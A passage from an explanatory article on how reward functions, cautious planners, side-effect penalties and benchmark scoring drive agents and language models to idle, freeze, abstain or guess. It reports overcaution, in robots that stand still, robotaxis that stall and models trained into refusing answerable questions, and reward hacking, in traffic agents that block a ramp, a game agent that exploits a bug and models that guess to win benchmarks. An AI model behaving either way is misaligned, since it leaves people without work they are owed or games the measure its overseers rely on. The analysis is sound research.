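| Full force throughout, slow success | 150 | 85 | −50 | −55 |
| Full force left for 44 steps, then right | 78 | 92 | 22 | −8 |
| 80% force left for 40 steps, then right | about 82 | 95 | about 48 | about 8 |

Idling isn't the best policy in any column. The gentler drive takes slightly longer, but its penalty per step is only 0.64 times as large because the penalty depends on the square of the force. A designer who tried only full-force drives in the last column would wrongly blame the reward function.

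Xiao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. Without extra guidance, their agent learned to reach the flag in one of ten trials and stayed at the bottom of the valley in the other nine. They call staying there suboptimal, and the last row of the table supports this even at the higher penalty.

The agent gets stuck because it starts by pushing more or less at random. Every push lowers its score and it hardly ever reaches the flag, so pushing less improves its score straight away. Once it has stopped pushing, it can't find the flag at all. *MountainCarContinuous v0*, the environment's original documentation, warns that an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough will learn not to move.

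### Cars that never leave the ramp

More training or a better learner might get the parked car moving, but when the reward function is at fault, a better learner can make things worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) demonstrates this with a traffic simulation in which cars on a ramp have to merge onto a highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a neural network sets the acceleration of the rest. The real objective is to keep the average commute short without much acceleration, but the network's reward function uses average speed in place of commute time.

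The two can favor different outcomes, though they seem interchangeable. Suppose 30 cars are on the highway and three are on the ramp. If the three merge and everyone slows to 16 metres per second, the average speed is 16. If the three stop on the ramp, they never get home, but the others drive at 20 and the average is about 18.

Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on the speed reward. The small networks merged their cars, slowing the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute. Giving the network finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the stated reward stayed about the same.

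One of the researchers sorted the trained policies by their true reward and labelled seven of 23 as problematic. That isn't a failure rate for networks in general, since the researchers chose the sizes and left out ambiguous cases. The pattern across sizes matters more, though it wasn't universal. Of the nine faulty reward functions in the paper, five led to a fall in true reward. In this traffic task the stated and true rewards were negatively correlated, unlike in the other environments Pan and colleagues checked.

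Some agents also stayed motionless in the Atari game Riverraid, where the reward was for surviving without shooting. They exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running. The plane was safe there and had nothing to shoot at.

Two later papers use the same traffic task to test repairs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the speed reward and learns a correction to it from preferences between trajectories of the ramp-blocking policy and those of a reference policy that imitates human driving. When the speed reward scores the worse trajectory higher, the method mainly lowers that trajectory's reward instead of raising the better one's. The repaired reward function produced policies that beat the reference policy in traffic and in three other tasks. In traffic,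 though, the method had no clear statistical advantage over every rival method. A program also generated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with preferences from real people.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the true reward correlates to some degree with the stated one during ordinary driving. Instead of trying to recover the true reward, the method trains the policy against the worst reward function that fits this assumption. A policy that departs far from ordinary driving then scores badly, because almost any reward could apply there. The resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that only keeps the agent close to the reference policy. The designer still has to guess how strong the correlation is.

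### The beginner's trap

An accurate crash penalty can also keep a beginner parked, as in the earlier CARLA example. Some designers therefore keep the penalty unrealistically low.

The medicine robot from earlier earns 10 for a delivery and 0 for idling. The table gives the largest crash penalty at which setting out is at least as good as staying on the dock, and this limit depends on the robot's skill.

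| Robot's success rate | Largest tolerable crash penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 15 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 98.5% | 657 |
| 99.1% | 1,101 |

Knox and colleagues draw a different conclusion from this dependence on skill. They propose setting the true crash penalty at the start but training the agent on a smaller one, which rises to the true value as the agent improves. The smaller penalty only guides learning temporarily, so the best policy at the end of training is still the one the designer wanted. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives well enough, to keep the agent from learning to do nothing.

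This answers the objection that a realistic penalty is the wrong objective, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn. If the penalty rises faster than the robot's skill, the robot goes back to its dock. Suppose the true penalty is 1,000 and the robot stops improving at a 98.5% success rate. It will do better by parking once the penalty passes 657. That is a learning failure only if some policy available to the robot could succeed more than 99% of the time. If a hand-written controller manages 99.1%, the reward function is fine and the robot needs better training, but if no available policy can pass 99%, the robot should stay parked.

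### Do rising penalties work in practice?

Robot experiments confirm that the trap exists. In *OptLayer* (2017), a simulated robot had to avoid hitting an obstacle and its own base. It never learned to avoid collisions when the penalty was 20, and when the penalty was 1,000 it collided less but also explored less.

In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019), a simulated robot helps a person into a garment, and the reward function penalises force on the person's body. When the force penalty was large throughout training, the robot and the person both avoided the task, because accidental contact was penalised so heavily. The researchers then trained policies with a small penalty until dressing succeeded, and refined them with a larger one.

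*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that was rewarded for following a commanded speed but could learn to stand still instead, because standing still reduced several penalties. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1 during training, so the robot first learned to walk in any way it could and then learned to walk well.

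A rising penalty isn't always necessary. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk without rolling its body too far. Two methods that recalculated the penalty's weight throughout training kept the roll within limits, but so did a well-chosen fixed weight. The advantage of adjusting the weight automatically is not having to find the right constant first.

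These penalties are for bumps, contact forces and posture. A crash penalty would have to rise much further to be strict enough for road driving, to around 100 million in the audit's CARLA example, and the agent would have to keep improving long after crashes had become rare.

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) addresses both causes of idling in one legged robot. The robot got its main reward for being at a target when the episode ended, and received penalties throughout, which were larger when it walked. To help it discover walking, the researchers rewarded any movement towards the target, then removed this reward after a few training iterations. But the robot also learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint. The objective was at fault here, because waiting postponed the walking penalties without delaying the final reward, and discounting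 made later penalties count less. A temporary reward would not have removed this incentive, so the researchers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some guidance is safe even if the designer never removes it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start with a potential, Φ, a number that the designer assigns to each situation. It might be higher the closer the agent is to its goal. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

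F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They prove that adding this reward never changes which policy is best. The agent gains potential when it arrives somewhere and gives it back when it leaves, so a detour or a loop earns nothing overall. Over a trajectory of N steps, every potential in the middle cancels, and with discounting the extra rewards add up to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The second term depends only on where the agent starts, which no policy can affect. The first term depends on where the trajectory ends, and *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that it can change which ending the agent prefers. In one example, an agent chooses between an ending worth 0 and an ending worth 100. If the designer gives the first ending a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the agent prefers the ending worth 0 for any discount factor above about 0.1. Setting the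 potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this.

With no discounting, the medicine robot's designer might set Φ to 0 on the dock, 4 at the halfway point, 8 outside the clinic and 0 once the trip is over. A delivery then earns extra rewards of 4, 4 and −8, which cancel, so its return is still 10. A crash at the halfway point earns an extra 4 and then −4, so its return is still −1,000. Idling is still worth 0, and p* stays at 0.990.

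Extra rewards for progress can teach an agent to go in circles if they don't cancel when it moves back. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. If every step loses 1 point and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back earn 1 point in total, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back also loses 3 points, so the two steps lose 2 points in total, as they would without the bonus.

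Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment behaves. Knox and colleagues' rising crash penalty comes with a weaker guarantee because reducing the penalty from 1,000 to 10 is like giving the crash a potential of 990, and an ending must have a potential of zero. Until the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy may be too reckless.

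For the same reason, potential-based guidance can only help with learning; it can't correct a reward function that makes idling the best policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that such guidance has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Xiao and colleagues caution that the equivalence may fail when a neural network stores the estimates.

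Guidance helps an agent only if it favours the right actions. In Mountain Car, Xiao and colleagues first used a potential that rose as the car moved right, towards the flag. The agent succeeded in two trials out of ten, compared with one trial without guidance, because the potential discouraged the car from backing up to gain momentum. They then used a potential that also depended on the action, and was higher when the car pushed in the direction it was already moving. With one version, which compares each action with the next, the agent succeeded in four trials. With another, which compares each action with the previous one, it succeeded in all ten.

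## Why do cautious planners and penalties on side effects end in standing still?

A robot can stand still even if nobody trained it with rewards. Many robots use a planner, a program that predicts how nearby people will move and searches for a safe path several times a second. If the planner finds no path that is safe enough, the robot stops. This can happen even in a crowd that a person would walk through. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010.

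### Why every path looks unsafe

A robot's basic planner assumes that each pedestrian will keep walking at the same velocity, with some random variation. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead they go, because there are no new observations to correct them. Suppose its error in a pedestrian's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. To be about 95% sure of missing that person, the robot must keep 0.6 metres clear on each side one second ahead, and 3 metres five seconds ahead. The five-second margin spans a six-metre corridor, so one person walking down the middle blocks every path.

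*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk, so better forecasts, which several research groups tried, don't rule out freezing. If people's paths don't depend on the robot, each extra person leaves less free space in the room, and in a dense enough crowd no free path remains. Even in a sparse crowd, a few friends walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so the robot makes a long detour around people who would have let it pass.

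Pedestrians in a crowd constantly adjust their paths to make room for one another, but the planner wrongly assumes that they will walk the same way whatever the robot does.

### Expecting people to make way

A designer could instead assume that people always give way. Trautman rejects this because the robot would then behave as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His method treats the robot as one more pedestrian. It considers possible sets of paths for everybody, including the robot, and starts from how probable each path is by itself. For every pair of walkers at every moment, it then multiplies the probability of the whole set by

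1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. A set of paths with a near-collision therefore becomes very improbable.

The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable set of paths, observes the crowd again and recalculates. If someone keeps walking straight at it, the new observations eventually outweigh the expectation that the person will move aside, and the robot goes around them.

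Trautman first tested the method on ten scenes from a video of pedestrians in Zurich. A planner that ignored cooperation took paths about 9% longer on average. But the people in the video were making room for a real pedestrian, whose start and goal the planner used, so the test couldn't show whether people would make room for a robot.

For *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues collected 488 runs in a university cafeteria. The robot had to cross six metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Diners barely noticed the first version, a camera and a laptop on wheels, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and added a tablet for a face and a sun hat. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid a collision, an operator stopped it and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

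The planner without cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, and the best cooperative planner in 19% of 108. But the cooperative planner happened to face sparser crowds. If it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the other planner and kept its own failure rate at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. Cooperation therefore seems to have halved the failure rate rather than cut it by two thirds. Neither planner was safe above 0.8 people per square metre, where human operators also found the robot extremely hard to steer.

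Excessive caution caused many of the failures. The planner without cooperation couldn't find a way through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, which the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting. A simpler planner drove straight towards the goal and slowed or stopped for anyone in the way. It was never unsafe, but it couldn't make progress through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Stopping may also have made it harder for people to help, because they can't tell whether a motionless robot is waiting for them or switched off. The cooperative robot instead kept turning on the spot to look for an opening.

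Researchers are still working on the problem, which *TASC* (2026) describes in much the same terms as Trautman did. *Frozone* (2020) predicts where pedestrians are likely to trap the robot and steers away from that zone, without relying on their cooperation. It aims only at moderately dense crowds, and says that freezing is hard to avoid in denser ones without people's help. In *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the robot follows a group of pedestrians going its way. This reduced freezing in tests on recorded crowds and on simulated people who reacted to the robot.

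A robot trained among simulated people who always step aside could learn to barge through. In the simulator used by *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), people don't react to the robot, which removes that risk but also means the robot can't learn that real people make room. The simulator also has only 20 people in 144 square metres, or 0.14 per square metre, far below the densities that stopped the cafeteria robots. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds report no tests at densities beyond those used in development.

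### Robotaxis that waited for an answer

A vehicle that stops on a road can do more harm than a robot that stops in a cafeteria. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes first sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

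Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the state regulator that these requests far exceeded their usual number from about 5 pm. Answers took longer, and some cars remained stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. A comment from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others.

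Most of the cars' decisions that day caused no trouble. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. According to the filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself, and some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic.

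The few bad stops were serious. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure doesn't fit with 829 cars and is probably the number of stops.

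Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of requests, and its account doesn't involve a reward function. The company introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Asking a person is a safe default as long as somebody answers quickly, but a blackout makes many cars ask at once. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive each minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that asks then will wait 15 minutes. Waymo now marks areas that have lost power so that its cars ask less often there.

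### When a penalty on change makes idling best

Caution can also be part of the reward function. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that must cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward function doesn't mention vases, the best policy breaks this one. A designer can't list everything a robot might break, so several researchers have proposed a general penalty on change:

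new return = task reward − β × change.

Here β (beta) is a weight the designer chooses. The change is the difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

If the weight is too large, the best policy is to do nothing. Suppose a plan earns a task reward of R and causes a change of D, while idling earns R₀ and causes no change. The plan beats idling only if R − βD > R₀, which means

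β < (R − R₀) / D.

Each plan has its own limit for β, and once β reaches the highest of these limits, no plan beats idling. The only exception would be a plan that earns more than idling and changes nothing, but almost any useful work changes something, if only the location of a parcel. Overman and Bayati (2026) prove in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that, under a related method of supervising AI agents, the agent always takes its cautious default action above some weight.

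The designer wants a weight β high enough to prevent damage but low enough to let the robot work. Suppose the parcel robot can drive through a flower bed, for a reward of 10 and a change of 4, or go around it, for a reward of 8 and a change of 1. Idling is worth 0. The robot drives through the flowers if β is below 0.67, goes around them if β is between 0.67 and 8, and stays on its dock if β is above 8.

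That range shrinks if the measure also counts the change the robot is supposed to make. If moving the parcel adds 3 to the change on both routes, the robot stays on its dock whenever β is above 2. If it adds 12, no value of β makes the robot go around the flowers. It drives through them when β is below 0.625 and stays on its dock when β is higher.

### Measuring what the agent can no longer do

The simplest measure of change is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the world could be in. The reachability of a state is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a discount factor. It is 1 if the agent is already there and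 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

change = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Here R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a second one rules out more states. Gains in reachability don't count in the formula.

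Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, including one where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the quickest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or a slightly longer route by pushing it sideways, which leaves it movable. Agents with the simple measure pushed the box into the corner because both pushes incurred the maximum penalty, while agents with relative reachability took the longer route.

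Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a broader measure, attainable utility preservation. The designer picks a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could still get under it after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

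penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward is the task reward minus λ × penalty / scale, where λ (lambda) plays the role of β and the scale is the sum of the values after doing nothing. The idea is that an action that ruins the agent's prospects under many arbitrary goals probably also ruins them under the goal the designer intended.

In most of the test worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then earn nothing more under any of the extra reward functions, so penalty / scale is 1 and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ. At the paper's default weight of λ = 0.67, that is 0.33. If λ is above 1, reaching the goal is worth less than idling, so the agent never finishes. As with the parcel, part of the penalty falls on completing the task itself.

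With suitable weights, the full method avoided the side effect in all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds. An ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. Relative reachability, with the settings from an earlier paper, failed in two of the worlds, but Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five with their other design choices. The results are therefore stronger evidence about those choices, which include the baseline, than about which measure of change is better.

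### Doing nothing compared with what?

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The last column of the table gives the unwanted behaviour each baseline encouraged in two gridworlds with conveyor belts.

| Baseline | Penalty for doing nothing | Unwanted behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state at the start | grows as the world changes by itself | takes sushi off the belt before a diner can eat it |
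| The state if the agent had never acted | none, unless the agent has already changed something | saves a vase, then puts it back on the belt to break |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | none at any time | neither |

A heavy penalty on any difference from the starting state makes an agent try to stop the world from changing, including ordinary changes such as a person eating lunch, rather than stand idle.

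The second baseline gives no penalty to an agent that never acts. But without the agent, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken, so an agent that saves it is penalized at every step while the vase stays whole. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue, then undoes the rescue to stop the penalty.

The third baseline, called stepwise inaction, penalises each effect only once, when the agent causes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. To catch delayed effects, such as those of placing a vase on a moving belt, the method must also predict what would happen next with and without the action. This baseline did best of the three in the tests. But it never penalises stopping, so, like a reward of zero for all inaction, it treats stopping in the middle of the road the same as stopping at the dock.

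The good results also depended on tuning. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. Outside a gridworld, a designer has no such score. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that the designer's early mistakes only leave the agent idle. This works if the careful plan is the first to become worthwhile as the weight falls. But in the flower-bed example with 12 added to each change, when the robot first leaves the dock, it drives through the flowers.

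### When is inaction worth its cost?

The best argument for a cautious default is that some mistakes are permanent. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game in which the designer writes a reward function, sees what the agent does and corrects it. A correction is enough if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but not if it wrecks an expensive machine. An idle robot loses a day's work, but the designer can still correct its reward function the next morning.

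Suppose the parcel robot finds a crate in its way. Pushing past it allows a delivery worth 10, but there is a 5% chance that the push destroys something irreplaceable in the crate, which carries a penalty of 1,000. The expected return from pushing is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, and the return from idling is 0. If the robot can ask somebody what is in the crate, with a penalty of 2 for the delay, and push only if it is safe, its expected return is 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5, so asking is the best choice. If the damage could be repaired, with a penalty of only 20, pushing straight away would have an expected return of 8.5 and would be better than asking.

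A robot with the right numbers would work this out without a penalty on change. The penalty is meant for a robot whose designer never thought about crates, so its reward function contains the 10 but not the 1,000. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ loosely as the designer's estimate of how wrong the reward function might be. Objectives that focus on the worst outcomes are another form of caution, but they can't account for a loss missing from the reward function either.

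The argument also holds only if waiting does little harm. In the crate example, asking scores higher than idling only if the delay lowers the reward by less than 9.5. An employee who answers within seconds keeps the loss well below that. For a car in front of an ambulance, the delay itself may be the irreversible harm, and the car's reward function could omit that harm as easily as it omits the vase.

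Doing nothing can itself cause a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel leads to a crash. Compared with that baseline, spilling coffee in the car counts as no change, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Turner and colleagues' measure has a worse problem here because it penalises gains as well as losses. They count gains so that the agent has no incentive to escape being switched off. But steering around the bend preserves everything the crash would have destroyed, so it counts as a very large change, and if the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the best policy is to let go of the wheel.

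Krakovna and colleagues suggest a different baseline for the car, such as continuing to follow the road, but acknowledge that one that works for every task is hard to define. Waymo eventually responded to the blackout with a fix specific to driving. The company told its cars to pull over and park out of the way, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

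## Why do scoring rules make language models guess, or stop answering?

A language model can also do nothing, by replying "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. A right answer corresponds to the parcel robot's success, abstaining to its idling, and a wrong answer to its crash. The scores for these outcomes determine when a model should answer. Developers use such scores to train models and to rank finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

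### Why a guess never loses

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. A wrong answer then scores the same as abstaining, so p* is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. There are finitely many plausible responses and at least one is right, so at least one must have a chance above zero. For example, someone who knows nothing about a stranger's birthday would gain 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date.

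The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess may be right but a blank answer always scores zero.

Kalai and his co-authors also checked how ten influential benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit, and the tenth gave partial credit. A developer who trains a model to abstain can therefore expect it to fall in the rankings. The later paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained,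 but o4-mini ranked higher because it got slightly more questions right.

The same paper tests a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows how this check affected four leading models of late 2025. In the last two columns, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the prompt explains the scoring.

| Model | Share right | Share right, with check | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and check |
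| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check looks harmful for every model under the usual scoring and helpful for every model once errors have a cost.

### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ (lambda). With these scores, the formula for p* becomes

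p* = λ / (1 + λ).

If λ is 4, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If its chances of being right on three questions are 95%, 70% and 30%, the expected scores for answering are 0.75, −0.5 and −2.5, so it should answer only the first.

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer give confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 beside the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) An examiner can get the same thresholds by giving partial credit for a blank. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 75%.

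No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. In the later paper's example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. This works only if models adjust to the stated penalty, and the evidence on this is mostly discouraging.

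### What training does with the three-way score

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for training two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, and a larger model judged their answers. The three-way reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, so λ was 1. The first three columns of numbers are percentages. The last is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which equals the average three-way reward multiplied by 100.

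| Model and reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, before training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Llama, right-or-wrong | 56.3 | 0 | 43.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama, three-way | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL's reward | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong | 37.0 | 0 | 63.0 | −26.0 |
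| Qwen, three-way | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL's reward | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | 2.1 |

Right-or-wrong training eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts, and also taught both models to find more right answers. The three-way reward cut errors sharply, but Llama gave fewer right answers than before training, and Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions.

The last column helps to separate a fault in the reward from a fault in the learning. Under the three-way reward, Llama scored 23.4 after training on that reward but 26.0 after training on KARL's, so at least part of its abstention was a learning failure. Qwen's abstention is harder to criticise, because it could answer few of the questions correctly and its cautious version scored best of the four under the same reward.

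The best version of Llama also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With these rates, the right-or-wrong version scores highest if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.5, KARL's version if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the three-way version if it is above 1.5. For medical advice, the model that abstained on more than half the questions might be the right one to use.

### The abstention trap

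Gao and colleagues attribute the excess caution to the models' training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and scores them. It then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Training makes responses more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

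Suppose a group of eight contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average score is −0.75, so each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, and training pushes the model towards abstaining. The same happens in any group of only wrong answers and abstentions, if abstaining scores higher than being wrong. Early in training, such groups greatly outnumbered the other groups from which a model can learn when to abstain.

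This push to abstain is correct for questions the model will never be able to answer. But it comes before the model has learned to answer the questions it could, and it carries over to those too. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. When they updated Llama on 64 questions at a time, it quickly reached 100% abstention. With larger batches, accuracy fell early on, but the model didn't end up abstaining on every question.

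KARL's reward depends on whether any response in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use right-or-wrong scoring instead. Under that scoring, the model learns nothing from a group containing only errors and abstentions, because every response scores zero. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward.

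Both stages matter. After the first stage alone, Llama was right 50.6% of the time and wrong 31.4%. When the first stage used only right-or-wrong scoring, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't reverse this because there were no abstentions to reward.

KARL avoids this problem by not setting an explicit penalty for errors. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one right answer, and in those groups abstaining scores as badly as a wrong answer. A designer who wanted the model to answer only when it was at least 80% likely to be right would not score abstention that way.

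In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice medical questions. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and r for abstaining, and they varied r. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
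| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite's sudden switch may be close to the best that model could do, even though it looks like a collapse. Before training, it got 46.8% of the questions right. A model with that accuracy that can't tell easy questions from hard ones should answer everything at a threshold of 0.375 and nothing at 0.5. Qwen started at 67.5%, and its abstentions rose more gradually. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

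Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems before training. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained, probably because training can only reinforce a response that the model sometimes produces.

### How a sound rule can silence a model

Even with a well-chosen penalty, training can teach a model to refuse questions it answers well. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which this happens. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, and each step changes how the model responds to many questions at once, whereas a rational chooser would treat each question separately.

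Suppose λ is 4, the model has a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, and it starts by answering 88% of both kinds. Answering an easy question scores 0.75 on average and answering a hard one scores −2.5, which average to −0.875, so the model starts at 0.88 × −0.875 = −0.77 per question. The best policy answers only the easy half and scores 0.375, while refusing everything scores 0. The quickest way to improve is to become less willing to answer in general, because answering hard questions loses more than answering easy ones gains.

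The model may learn to tell the two kinds apart later, but by then it rarely answers, so it is rarely rewarded for a right answer. If it answers with probability s, the reward's effect on its willingness to answer is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at s = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at s = 0.0001.

Developers usually expect another force to prevent such drift. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the two models' response probabilities differ. Since the original model answered most questions, this penalty should pull the new one back towards answering. Che and colleagues show that the strength of the pull is

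β × s(1 − s) × (v₀ − v),

where v is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers, and v₀ is its original value. The last part grows as the model drifts, but the factor s(1 − s) shrinks much faster, so the pull fades along with the reward's push.

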